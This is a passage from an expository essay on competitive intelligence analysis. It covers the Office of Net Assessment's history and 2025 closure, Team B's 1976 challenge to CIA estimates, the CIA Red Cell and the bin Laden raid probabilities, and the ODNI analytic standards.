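People drew opposite conclusions from the new figure. Some thought that a government willing to spend an eighth of its output on arms must be more determined, and so more dangerous. Marshall was more interested in the strain, because the Soviet Union would find a long competition much harder to sustain if each of its tanks cost twice as much as Americans had believed. Counting tanks could not settle the disagreement, since both sides accepted the same count.

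Marshall also questioned the CIA's estimate of the size of the Soviet economy. He supported Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union and argued that the CIA greatly overestimated Soviet living standards, and therefore the economy as a whole. He also paid economists at RAND to add up what Soviet leaders spent on their empire, such as cheap oil for Eastern Europe and help for Cuba, costs that no defence budget included.

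Small changes like these add up. Suppose the CIA puts Soviet defence spending at 15 units and the Soviet economy at 100, a burden of 15 per cent. If the economy is really 75, the same spending is a burden of 20 per cent. If the empire costs another 3 units, the burden is 24 per cent. By the late 1980s the CIA's estimate was 15 to 17 per cent, while Marshall and economists close to him thought the true figure was well above 20.

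In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a defence budget of 77 billion roubles, nearly four times the figure published for the year before. In 1990 he said that defence took 18 per cent of national income. The same spending would be a smaller share of gross national product, probably nearer to the CIA's estimate than to Marshall's, because the Soviet definition of national income left out most services. Gorbachev may not have known the full cost either, because Soviet officials set the prices of weapons with little regard to what it cost to make them.

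Economists still disagree about the right number. The CIA's estimate from the early 1970s was clearly wrong, and Marshall attacked it for sound reasons, but his own higher figures remain unproven. His contribution to the correction is also unclear, since the CIA changed its estimate when it got new price data and might have done so without him.

One of Marshall's ideas has a clearer link to policy. He had argued since his time at RAND that the United States should compete where the Soviet Union would have to spend most to keep up. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, adopted the idea under the name "competitive strategies". The Soviet Union collapsed five years later for many reasons, and nobody can isolate the policy's effect.

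### How the office lasted

The inspectors found fourteen people in the office: ten civilians and one officer from each of four services. Its budget was about $21 million in 2020 and $10 million to $20 million in other years. The Pentagon spends about $850 billion a year, so saving money would not be a plausible reason to close the office.

Its director reported straight to the secretary, so officials in between could not water down his papers. Krepinevich, a former member of the staff, writes in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* that Marshall told analysts to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom, which was easier in an office that answered only to the secretary. But direct access also made the office dependent on the secretary. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, notes that the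 office's influence often depended on the secretary's priorities and on how well he got on with the director.

Secrecy also protected the office from criticism, because few potential critics saw its papers. The staff delivered almost everything on paper, with orders not to pass it on, and the director approved every recipient.

Marshall also had friends among his former staff, who moved into universities, industry, think tanks and government. One of them, James Roche, became secretary of the Air Force under George W. Bush. The Pentagon considered closing the office in 2013 but kept it. The defence authorisation act for 2015 then required the director to report directly to the secretary of defence, which made it harder for officials to fold the office into a larger department.

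When Marshall retired, an acting director filled in for four months before James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over. A Washington Post report from the time, cited in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, linked Baker's appointment to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter's wish for assessments of near-term as well as distant threats. The office continued for ten years after its founder retired, with a somewhat different job.

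### Claims of influence

Yang credits the office with exposing Soviet weaknesses, advancing the "revolution in military affairs", advocating Air-Sea Battle and helping to shape the American response to China. The revolution in military affairs was the idea that precision weapons, sensors and computer networks would change war as thoroughly as tanks and aircraft had between the world wars. Evidence that the office advanced or advocated an idea doesn't show that a secretary of defense decided anything differently because of it.

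Donald Rumsfeld's second term as secretary, which began in 2001, offers better evidence. The New York Times reports that he relied heavily on Marshall for ways of fighting that used speed, precision weapons and better surveillance to defeat an enemy quickly. American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, but then fought insurgents for years, and these ideas were of little help against them. Critics complained that the office ignored the wars the Pentagon was fighting. Rumsfeld plainly used the office's work, but it would be difficult to argue that it improved his judgement.

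Air-Sea Battle was a concept for a war with China in which stealthy bombers and submarines would destroy China's long-range radars in a "blinding campaign" before a larger naval assault. An office that promotes such a concept is no longer just identifying opportunities. It has a stake in defending a plan to strike a nuclear power, so a defense secretary has reason to treat its later papers on China as cautiously as he would the Navy's.

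The most impressive claim, from Krepinevich, is that in the 1990s the office's analysts concluded that China meant to build the means to overturn the American-led order, while most of Washington expected it to become a responsible partner. He is not a neutral source, but the office's interest in China at that time is well documented.

Like the Israeli reviewers' warning of September 2023, this success has to be weighed against the misses, but most of the office's papers are secret. The office ran thousands of war games and commissioned a great many studies, so some were bound to fit later events. In 2003 Marshall commissioned a paper on abrupt climate change, since made public, which described Britain having a Siberian climate by 2020. This did not happen. Peter Schwartz, who co-wrote the paper, said that it explored an unlikely disaster and was not a prediction. That is a fair defence, and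 imagining unlikely disasters is a sensible use of public money, but by the same reasoning the office's successes should not count as forecasts either.

Chen Zhou, a Chinese general and the main author of four of his country's defence white papers, said in 2012 that Marshall had been one of the most important figures in changing Chinese military thinking. He added that he and his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote. Chen had no reason to flatter a Pentagon office. If he was right, some of Marshall's ideas on future warfare may have helped the rival that worried Marshall's staff.

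The inspectors interviewed five senior officials who regularly received the office's papers. All five were generally satisfied and regarded the office as an honest broker outside the Pentagon bureaucracy. One had been about to pay for a study of Chinese strategic plans when he found that the office had already done one. Another used its papers in the analyses he prepared before decisions. The office clearly helped these officials, but people who regularly receive a small office's papers are the readers most likely to value them, and the inspectors did not ask the five whether the papers had turned out to be right.

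### The critics' case

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, began investigating the office in 2019. His most serious charge was that it had stopped producing net assessments. In a Senate speech, *Office of Net Assessment* (2022), he said the office's own director had stated in 2018 that it had not produced one since 2007.

The inspectors, citing the office's annual report, counted two net assessments in 2020 alone. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a net assessment. According to Grassley's earlier speech in the Congressional Record (2020), Baker conceded only that there had been no *annual* net assessments since 2007. The office had eight categories of product, from outlines to "mature" assessments. Still, it seems to have gone many years without finishing a major comparison. Contractors produced 303 of the 374 papers it recorded between March 2016 and November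 2020. The Washington Times (2020) reported Grassley's complaint that in April 2020 the Pentagon had removed the word "shall" from the directive's phrase about producing net assessments.

The contractors' work was uneven. Fox News quotes emails from 2016 in which Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, told Baker he had heard people call the studies "derivative" and "college-level". He said one contractor had copied text from a World Bank report.

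The inspectors found signs of the same problem in how the office chose its contractors. Two analysts scored each proposal independently, and the office's rules barred funding for any proposal that both rated marginal. In 2020 both rated a proposal called "Anticipating a Major Shift in U.S. Military Strategy" marginal, and the office still paid $360,603 for it. The office also funded a $648,728 study of civilisation and barbarism in world politics, although one reviewer had read the proposal five times without finding its purpose. The director and chief of staff could not explain either decision.

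Grassley also objected to particular papers. In a letter to the new secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth (Grassley 2025), he singled out one that traced American belligerence to Scotch-Irish culture and another on Vladimir Putin's brain and movements. He thought neither had anything to do with comparing military strength. He is wrong in principle, because a net assessment has to cover how each side's leaders think and why each side fights. But a relevant subject doesn't guarantee a good paper, and diagnosing a foreign leader from his movements is a doubtful way to learn how he decides.

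The contracts were also badly run. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) found that officials had wrongly approved $9.8 million in invoices. Grassley told the Senate that the office had no clue what it was paying for. But most of the failures listed in the audit were those of the separate Pentagon service that awarded and managed the contracts, and its delays had put $4.6 million of the office's 2021 budget at risk.

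Baker and the inspectors disagreed most sharply about written rules. The inspectors wanted procedures for choosing, producing and checking the office's own papers, and pointed to the analytic standards that intelligence agencies must follow. Baker refused, saying that good intellectual work does not come from more elaborate regulations and that readers were satisfied.

He had a point about choosing questions, since no procedure would have told an analyst in 1973 to investigate the price of Soviet tanks. But the inspectors mainly wanted analysts to record their sources and the basis of their conclusions, which seems unlikely to stifle anyone. Without such records, the office had already been unable to show that Stefan Halper, a professor it had hired, had visited the places or met the people named in his contract.

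The secrecy that protected the office also made it hard to evaluate. All five of the satisfied officials wanted a way to find out what it had written. Grassley had complained that the office classified its entire list of contracts, and the inspectors confirmed that it had marked a list of unclassified titles secret. A secretary who wanted to know whether the office was any good had to rely mostly on the director and on readers the director had chosen.

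### Closure and restoration

In a letter dated 7 February 2025, Grassley questioned whether the office was doing its job and asked for every net assessment since 2007. On 13 March Hegseth ordered the office to close. According to Breaking Defense, in his memo he moved the civilian staff to other Pentagon jobs, sent the officers back to their services, and told officials to end all the office's contracts. He also gave the deputy secretary thirty days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with the secretary's priorities.

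Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the decision would focus resources on the most pressing national security challenges. In the fuller statement reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2025), the Pentagon promised to keep meeting its statutory requirements and making long-term assessments. Parnell did not point to any assessment that the office had got wrong.

Politics probably contributed to the closure. Halper had also been an FBI informant who reported on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the office's payments to him had made it a target for Trump's supporters. Yang notes that the day after the closure, a Pentagon account on X accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Saving money was a weak reason to close the office, since it cost only about 0.0025 per cent of the defence budget.

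Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, called the closure "shortsighted". Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, said the period resembled the Cold War and that the Pentagon was giving up an office that had helped its leaders through it. Mahnken runs the think tank that Krepinevich used to lead, so two of the office's most prominent defenders came from the circle around Marshall. This doesn't make them wrong, but officials outside that circle had seen too little of the office's work to defend it.

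On 24 October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office at a lower rank. Its budget is also smaller than before.

The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), current to August 2026, lists Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". It records that Hegseth abolished both the office and the director's post on 13 March 2025, and that Baker's term ended the same day. It names no successor and does not mention a restoration.

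The two accounts are compatible if the new office ranks below the posts that the historians track. They list senior posts, such as the secretary's principal assistants, a rank that Marshall and Baker both held. A restored office whose head reports to a lower official would not appear. That arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the 2015 act, which requires the director to report directly to the secretary, unless Congress has since changed the law or another official holds the title.

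As of 2026, the Pentagon appears to have a net assessment office without a director of the old rank. Some of the office's former subjects have moved elsewhere. It used to invite research proposals on machine intelligence, but a separate Pentagon committee now also handles long-range questions about AI.

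## Team B in 1976 and the CIA Red Cell since 2001

In 1976, a group of outsiders, usually called Team B, attacked the CIA's view of what Soviet leaders meant to do with their weapons. Andrew Marshall was disputing the agency's figures for Soviet defence spending at the same time. Team B is the best-known American case of competitive analysis. Its sponsors picked people who already disagreed with the official estimates and gave them a few months with the secret evidence. The CIA's Red Cell, set up in the week of the September 2001 attacks, is a small unit of the agency's own staff who are allowed to write what their colleagues would not. Team B shifted the national debate but got much of its subject wrong. The Red Cell has lasted far longer and caused less trouble, but there is little public evidence that it has changed a decision.

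### Who asked for Team B

The idea for Team B came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the president. Its members in 1975 included the physicist Edward Teller, the inventor Edwin Land and George Shultz, a former Treasury secretary. They believed that the National Intelligence Estimates were underestimating the growth of Soviet strategic weapons, the long-range nuclear missiles and bombers that could reach the United States. In August 1975 they proposed to President Gerald Ford that another team analyse the same evidence in competition with the agencies.

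The main official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). In his last months as director, Colby deflected the board's proposal by suggesting that it first examine an estimate then in preparation. The heads of the other agencies unanimously supported him. Three board members examined the estimate and found weaknesses in it, and in April 1976 the board asked again. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed. Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'* (Los Angeles Times) that Bush "caved in" to pressure from Ford, who was fighting off Ronald Reagan's challenge for the Republican nomination.

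Colby resisted the board's proposal, although he had proposed a challenge mechanism in 1973. He had wanted a procedure that would question any judgement, whichever way it leaned, while the board wanted a review of one judgement that its members already thought was wrong.

Board members helped choose the team. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists the members who joined him that August, including Paul Wolfowitz, a future deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, the general who had tried out devil's advocates for Colby in 1974. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator who had become a leading critic of the talks with Moscow. The purpose, according to a later internal CIA memo, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, was to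 find out whether the evidence could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet intentions, but nobody commissioned a team to do the same for a less threatening view.

### Two quiet panels and a loud one

There were three B Teams. One studied Soviet missile accuracy, another studied Soviet air defences, and Pipes's panel studied Soviet objectives. Each worked apart from the agencies' analysts, who were already writing the 1976 estimate, then met them to argue over the drafts.

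The panels on accuracy and air defence had narrow questions and shared measurements. Accuracy mattered because the United States kept its land-based missiles in hardened silos, which a warhead could destroy only by landing very close. Halving the typical miss distance is about as effective against a silo as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so small disagreements about Soviet test flights had large consequences. The air defence panel asked whether the Soviet Union could stop American bombers. The Senate committee found real exchange on these technical questions and thought the outsiders had clearly contributed constructively. It deliberately did not judge who was right, so its praise applies to the procedure.

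Test flights could not show whether Soviet leaders would start a war they thought they could win. In Treverton and Gabbard's terms, this question was a mystery, and evidence about weapons could support several answers. The Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official who thought it should have been obvious that outsiders could not usefully produce an "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives.

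Bad management made the problem worse. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known professors and generals. Pipes's panel spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Then somebody leaked its conclusions, against the instructions of Bush and the board's chairman, and The New York Times published an article about them on 26 December 1976. Ford, for whom the board had arranged the exercise, had less than a month left in office and could do little with it.

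The committee rejected a press claim that the outsiders had completely reversed the official estimate. But few newspaper readers could check this, because both documents were secret. The leak gave opponents of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, an argument that appeared to rest on the best intelligence available. Supporters of détente could not answer it in public without revealing classified information.

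### How Team B's claims fared

Pipes and his colleagues on Team B accused the agencies' analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does. American policy rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if the other can still destroy it in return, but Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as winnable. The panel also complained that analysts explained each new Soviet weapon separately and never asked what all the weapons together were for. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

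The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends these criticisms and holds that American analysts continue to make the same mistakes. The criticisms are good, and Marshall's staff also tried to see the balance as Soviet officers saw it. But they concern method, and don't show which way the estimate was wrong.

The panel's factual record was poor. Its members described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, when growth was slowing towards stagnation. They credited the Soviet Union with about twice as many Backfire bombers as it could produce, as the Center for American Progress points out. There was also no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of finding American submarines without using sound. The panel found this hard to understand, given how much the Soviet Union had spent on the research, and suggested that the navy might have deployed such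 a system already. The analysts who dismissed Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes made a similar mistake in 2002.

The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had once worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA. He reviewed the declassified records and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank hostile to Team B's former members, says the CIA admitted in 1989 that it had "substantially overestimated" the Soviet threat. If the official figures were already too high, Team B would have pushed them further from the truth. After the Cold War, the Office of Net Assessment paid for interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. The interviewers concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred.

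Two members of the Senate committee defended the exercise. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, said the estimates had repeatedly erred in the same direction. They had said that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it would not greatly exceed that number, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, thought it reasonable to have people who had doubted the estimates investigate this record. He compared it to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and argued that anyone reviewing that error in 1962 would have wanted analysts who had been sceptical of the gap. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

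These arguments support holding a review more strongly than they support accepting its conclusions. Past underestimates suggested that the agencies were biased, but could not show how large a correction was needed or whether analysts had already made one. A panel whose members all think an estimate is too low can show how strong the case for a higher one is. Like an Israeli *ipcha* paper, the panel's report can't show which estimate is right, and its readers need to know that it is advocacy.

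Moynihan proposed judging the competing lines of argument by an "objective standard", which was how well each predicted and explained events. Pipes's panel eventually did poorly by that standard, although nobody could have known this in 1978. Pipes continued to defend the exercise. In his essay *Team B*, written ten years after it, he credited it with helping to turn American strategists away from mutual assured destruction. He may be right, but this would mean that a flawed estimate helped to change nuclear strategy.

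Gary Hart, a Democratic member of the committee, called the exercise "camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the armed services already helped write the estimates and could record dissents. The committee as a whole thought the board had been right to want outside criticism. But it also thought the choice of members for the objectives panel had predetermined the outcome. It recommended continuing outside reviews, with panels representing a broad range of views and closer supervision by whoever had commissioned them.

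American analytic training now uses "Team A/Team B" as the name for an ordinary structured debate. Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023) quotes Heuer, who objected to this because he remembered the original as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries" and thought it a poor model. Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, however, political leaders who thought the agencies too cautious about Iraq used Team B as the model for a Pentagon cell set up to re-examine the links between terrorist groups and their sponsors.

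### How the Red Cell began

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, called in his chief of staff and Jami Miscik, the CIA's deputy director for analysis. White House officials were expecting more attacks, and Tenet wanted a group that would think of possibilities other analysts had missed. According to an article reposted on the blog Isegoria, his instructions were "Tell me things others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts set up the unit the next morning. Tenet chose the name Red Cell because he thought it sounded alluring and conspiratorial.

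He had reason to think his existing staff would not do this work. The CIA's inspector general later found only one piece of alternative analysis from the relevant group in the agency's counterterrorism centre before the attacks. Analysts there recalled that they "did not have the luxury" of doing more.

The Red Cell's first members included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. Junior and senior CIA analysts worked alongside an analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and a CIA case officer, who normally handled spies. Miscik wanted people who could combine existing reports in new ways. Richard Shryock had similarly argued in 1974 that a challenger needed a different perspective more than expert knowledge. Paul Frandano, who co-directed the unit for its first four years, said that Tenet had told its members to "piss off senior analysts",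 and that they weren't doing their job if they didn't.

Some senior analysts resented the questions from non-experts, and others later admitted that they had envied the Red Cell's freedom. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, had a more serious complaint. She thought the early unit was too male and too white, and so probably missed how people in developing countries saw things. People chosen for their unusual thinking can still share a background, which can keep them from noticing an assumption just as working in the same office can.

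The Red Cell first worked on terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes a small staff, mainly CIA analysts, with some people on temporary tours from other agencies. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* describes the staff as willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code".

### The memos

A typical early memo was three pages long. In "The View from Usama's Cave" and "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy", the writers speculated about what Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, might be thinking. The unit's charge, which Marchio reproduces, was to "provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment", so its writers could speculate without having to state the CIA's official judgement. But a reader cannot tell from such a memo how likely the idea is.

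Philip Mudd, then a senior manager of counterterrorism analysis, said he didn't object to what the Red Cell wrote but always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" One of George Carver's officers had asked nearly the same question about devil's advocates in 1974. Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, gave a partial answer. He thought policymakers depended on authoritative analysis but were drawn to unorthodox views because they knew the world was complex and mistrusted anyone who offered only one outcome.

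WikiLeaks published two of the Red Cell's memos in 2010. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching materials for Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* recommend one of them as a model, "Afghanistan: Sustaining West European Support for the NATO-led Mission", dated 11 March 2010. The Dutch government had just collapsed in a dispute over keeping troops in Afghanistan, and the memo warned that something similar might happen in France and Germany. Most voters there opposed the war but did not care much about it, which let their leaders ignore them. The memo suggested messages to use if that changed. French voters might respond to the harm that Afghan civilians would suffer after a withdrawal, and Germans to the danger of terrorism, drugs and refugees. The memo also recommended Afghan women as messengers.

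The memo contains advice on how to influence voters in allied countries, which goes well beyond analysis. France and Germany kept troops in Afghanistan for some time, but no public evidence links that to the memo. Its clearest effect came from the leak, which let critics of the war quote it as proof that the CIA wanted to manipulate European opinion.

The other memo, from February 2010, considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". It cited Americans who had taken part in or paid for violence abroad, including David Headley, who had scouted targets for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. It argued that foreign governments might then refuse to hand over suspects, or demand that Washington hand over Americans. This memo is a better example of what the Red Cell can do, because it makes the reader look at American policy as a foreign official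 would. But "what if" papers make no predictions, so they can't be checked against events.

The strongest official praise for the Red Cell comes from *Analysis*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report. The commission called the unit "especially valuable" on Libya, which had agreed in 2003 to give up its banned weapons programmes, but explained why only in the classified version. Its verdict deserves weight because its members had seen the Red Cell's papers and were harsh about most of what they examined, but an outsider cannot tell whether any official acted on those papers.

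The commissioners still warned against leaving dissent to a single office. They thought such an office would lose credibility over time, become unattractive to good analysts and eventually develop its own biases. They wanted the head of the intelligence agencies to assign devil's advocates case by case, so that no one would always have to criticise colleagues. They also wanted all analysts to learn to question their own assumptions. Temporary tours in the Red Cell address part of this objection by rotating the staff.

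The leaked memos show that the Red Cell was still working six years after Tenet left the agency, and Clement wrote that it "continues to this day". It is not publicly known whether it was still operating in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026 the CIA announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had withdrawn several older analyses as biased, including a 2015 paper on LGBT activists in the Middle East. Stabile (2026) defended one of the withdrawn papers in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* and called the decision a sign of politicisation. Neither side mentioned the Red Cell in explaining the withdrawals. But a unit meant to annoy people depends on a director who will protect it, and analysts may be less willing to write provocative papers if a later director might publicly disown them.

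### The odds that bin Laden was in Abbottabad

The best-documented American decision involving a red team came in the spring of 2011. CIA officers had followed a man they took for bin Laden's courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a tall man walked in the yard but never left the compound. He could have been bin Laden, but the evidence also fitted another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. President Barack Obama had to choose between a special forces raid, an air or drone strike, and waiting for more information.

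The Council on Foreign Relations lists the Red Cell's analyses before the raid as an example of successful red teaming, but does not describe any effect on the decision. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, also had analysts who had not worked on the case do a separate review.

Obama received widely differing estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects them from published accounts. The CIA officer leading the hunt put the chance as high as 95 per cent, while most people thought it was about 80 per cent. Michael Morell, then one of the CIA's most senior officials, estimated 60 per cent because his involvement in the mistaken judgement on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of partial evidence. The red team gave the lowest estimate, either 30 or 40 per cent depending on the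 account. emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After Bin Laden* (2011), which quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, reports that Leiter gave a figure of about 40 per cent at a White House meeting.

Obama complained that his advisers were giving him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. Robert Gates, by then secretary of defense and sceptical of the intelligence, remembers him calling it a "50/50 crapshoot" however one looked at it. Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid* draws these accounts from oral histories released in 2026. A week after the raid, Obama told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

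Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama could have done better by combining the estimates. If one urn holds 40 per cent red marbles and another holds 80 per cent, someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of drawing red. In the same way, two equally believable estimates of 40 and 80 per cent combine to 60 per cent, or to 67 if the higher one is twice as believable. A range always implies a single number in this way, even if nobody states it. Treating 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent as equally believable gives an average of 69 per cent, well above Obama's figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he gave the lowest estimates too much weight, or fell back on fifty-fifty, as people often do when a problem is complicated.

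They would also discount the red team's estimate, because its members had instructions to be sceptical. Leaving it out of the average gives 78 per cent. Whether this is fair depends on what Leiter's reviewers thought their job was. If they were writing the equivalent of an *ipcha* paper, their number was not an honest estimate and did not belong in the average. If they were closer to the Israeli department's shadow analysts, their figure deserved full weight, and perhaps more, because they had no stake in the hunt. The president needed to know which it was, so a red team that gives a probability should state whether it believes that figure.

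Averaging also works only if everyone has seen the same material, as Obama's advisers mostly had. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start by thinking that a war is 5 per cent likely. One learns that a country is secretly importing arms and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The right combined estimate is probably higher than either, since each analyst lacks the other's evidence.

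The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama meant he did not know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide anyway, not that the odds were even. On Kay's reading, Obama also meant that the percentages concealed this uncertainty. Kay may well be right about what Obama meant, but a president who chooses a raid still has to believe that bin Laden's presence is likely enough to justify the risk, even if he never puts a number on it.

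How much the probability estimate mattered depends on the stakes. If a successful raid would do as much good as a failed one would do harm, the raid is worth ordering at any probability above 50 per cent. If success would do twice as much good as failure would do harm, the threshold falls to one in three, and every estimate except the very lowest justifies the raid. If failure would do one and a half times as much harm as success would do good, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Obama's estimate of fifty-fifty is then too low to justify the raid, but the average estimate of 69 per cent is high enough. Obama ordered the raid while believing the odds were roughly even, so the low estimates did not stop him, though they probably made him more aware of the risk. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Obama would have lost the 2012 election if the raid had failed.

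Obama heard a good deal about how confident each adviser was, but Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should also have told him how far their estimate might move if he waited. If another month of watching could push an estimate of 70 per cent up to 95 or down to 20, that is a reason to wait, unless the delay might let the target escape. But there is reason to decide now if the estimate is the same and there is no prospect of better evidence.

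Bin Laden was there, and American forces killed him on 2 May 2011, local time. The leader of the hunt, who had been 95 per cent sure, had the best Brier score, 0.0025 (lower is better), while a forecast of 40 per cent scored 0.36. An analyst who was equally sure in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons would have scored 0.90. One raid cannot show whether confident analysts or sceptical reviewers are the better guides.

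### Teaching soldiers to red-team

After 2001 the armed forces also adopted red teams. According to a Foreign Policy magazine account reposted by Red Teams, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, got one in April 2006 after an order from Donald Rumsfeld. The team's job was to offer the commander other viewpoints, challenge common assumptions and anticipate the unintended consequences of his actions.

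The Army had by then opened a school for such staff, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Its handbook contains short exercises designed to keep rank from influencing how a group judges ideas. In "Five Will Get You Twenty-Five", everyone writes an idea on an unsigned card and the group passes the cards around. Five people score each idea out of five, for a maximum of 25, and the group discusses the ideas with the highest totals.

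Training a red team does not ensure that a commander will listen to it. In the 1990s, as Zenko recounted at the Council on Foreign Relations, a small red team at the Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly got weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The agency did little about the weaknesses the team reported, even though the team had plain, checkable results, which writers of Red Cell memos usually lack.

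The Army appears to have closed its school in 2021. Commercial trainers still teach its exercises to companies.

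## Written analytic standards in the United States and Britain

A red team examines only the papers it is given. After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, the US Congress wanted rules that would instead bind every analyst on every finished report, and British officials later wrote similar ones. The American rules have lasted nearly twenty years and evaluators have graded thousands of reports against them, but nobody has shown that the reports became more accurate.

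### What Congress required

The president's commission reported in March 2005, but Congress had already passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The Act created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, a job that the head of the CIA had done until then. Three sections of the Act concern how analysts reason.

Section 1017 requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies carry out "alternative analysis", commonly called red-team analysis. This put Colby's 1973 idea into law 31 years later. But the duty applies only "as appropriate", so the section does not require a challenge to any particular report.

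Section 1019 requires the director to appoint a person or office to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available intelligence. The reviewers cannot help write the reports, and must regularly examine those on selected subjects. Congress also listed the questions they should ask, and every one matches a mistake over Iraq. One is whether analysts described how reliable their sources were, which was a problem with Curveball. Others are whether analysts admitted uncertainty, separated evidence from assumptions, and considered alternative explanations, such as that the aluminium tubes were for rockets.

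Section 1020 requires the director to name an official to whom analysts can take complaints about bias or political pressure. Congress gave this protection only to analysts in the director's own office.

### Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, known as ODNI, turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007. The present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had minor amendments since. It sets five standards. Reports must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and they must show good "tradecraft", the agencies' word for professional method. Tradecraft has nine rules of its own:

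1. Describe how good the sources and methods are.
2. State how uncertain the main judgements are, and why.
3. Keep evidence separate from assumptions and judgements.
4. Consider other explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what the reader needs to know, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether the judgement has changed since earlier reports.
8. Make the most accurate judgement possible, and don't avoid difficult ones.
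9. Use charts, maps or pictures where they help.

The seventh rule counters the habit Cooper called layering, since an analyst who has to explain whether a judgement has changed must look at the old one again. Reviewers can check whether a report follows most of the rules by reading it, but they have to wait for events to check its accuracy. ODNI partly solved this by telling analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to assess later.

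Analysts who describe a likelihood in words have to use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
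| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. For example, someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

The Israeli reviewers' example of a vague estimate was that the likelihood of war has risen because of the danger of miscalculation. An analyst following the directive might replace it with something like this (the details are invented):

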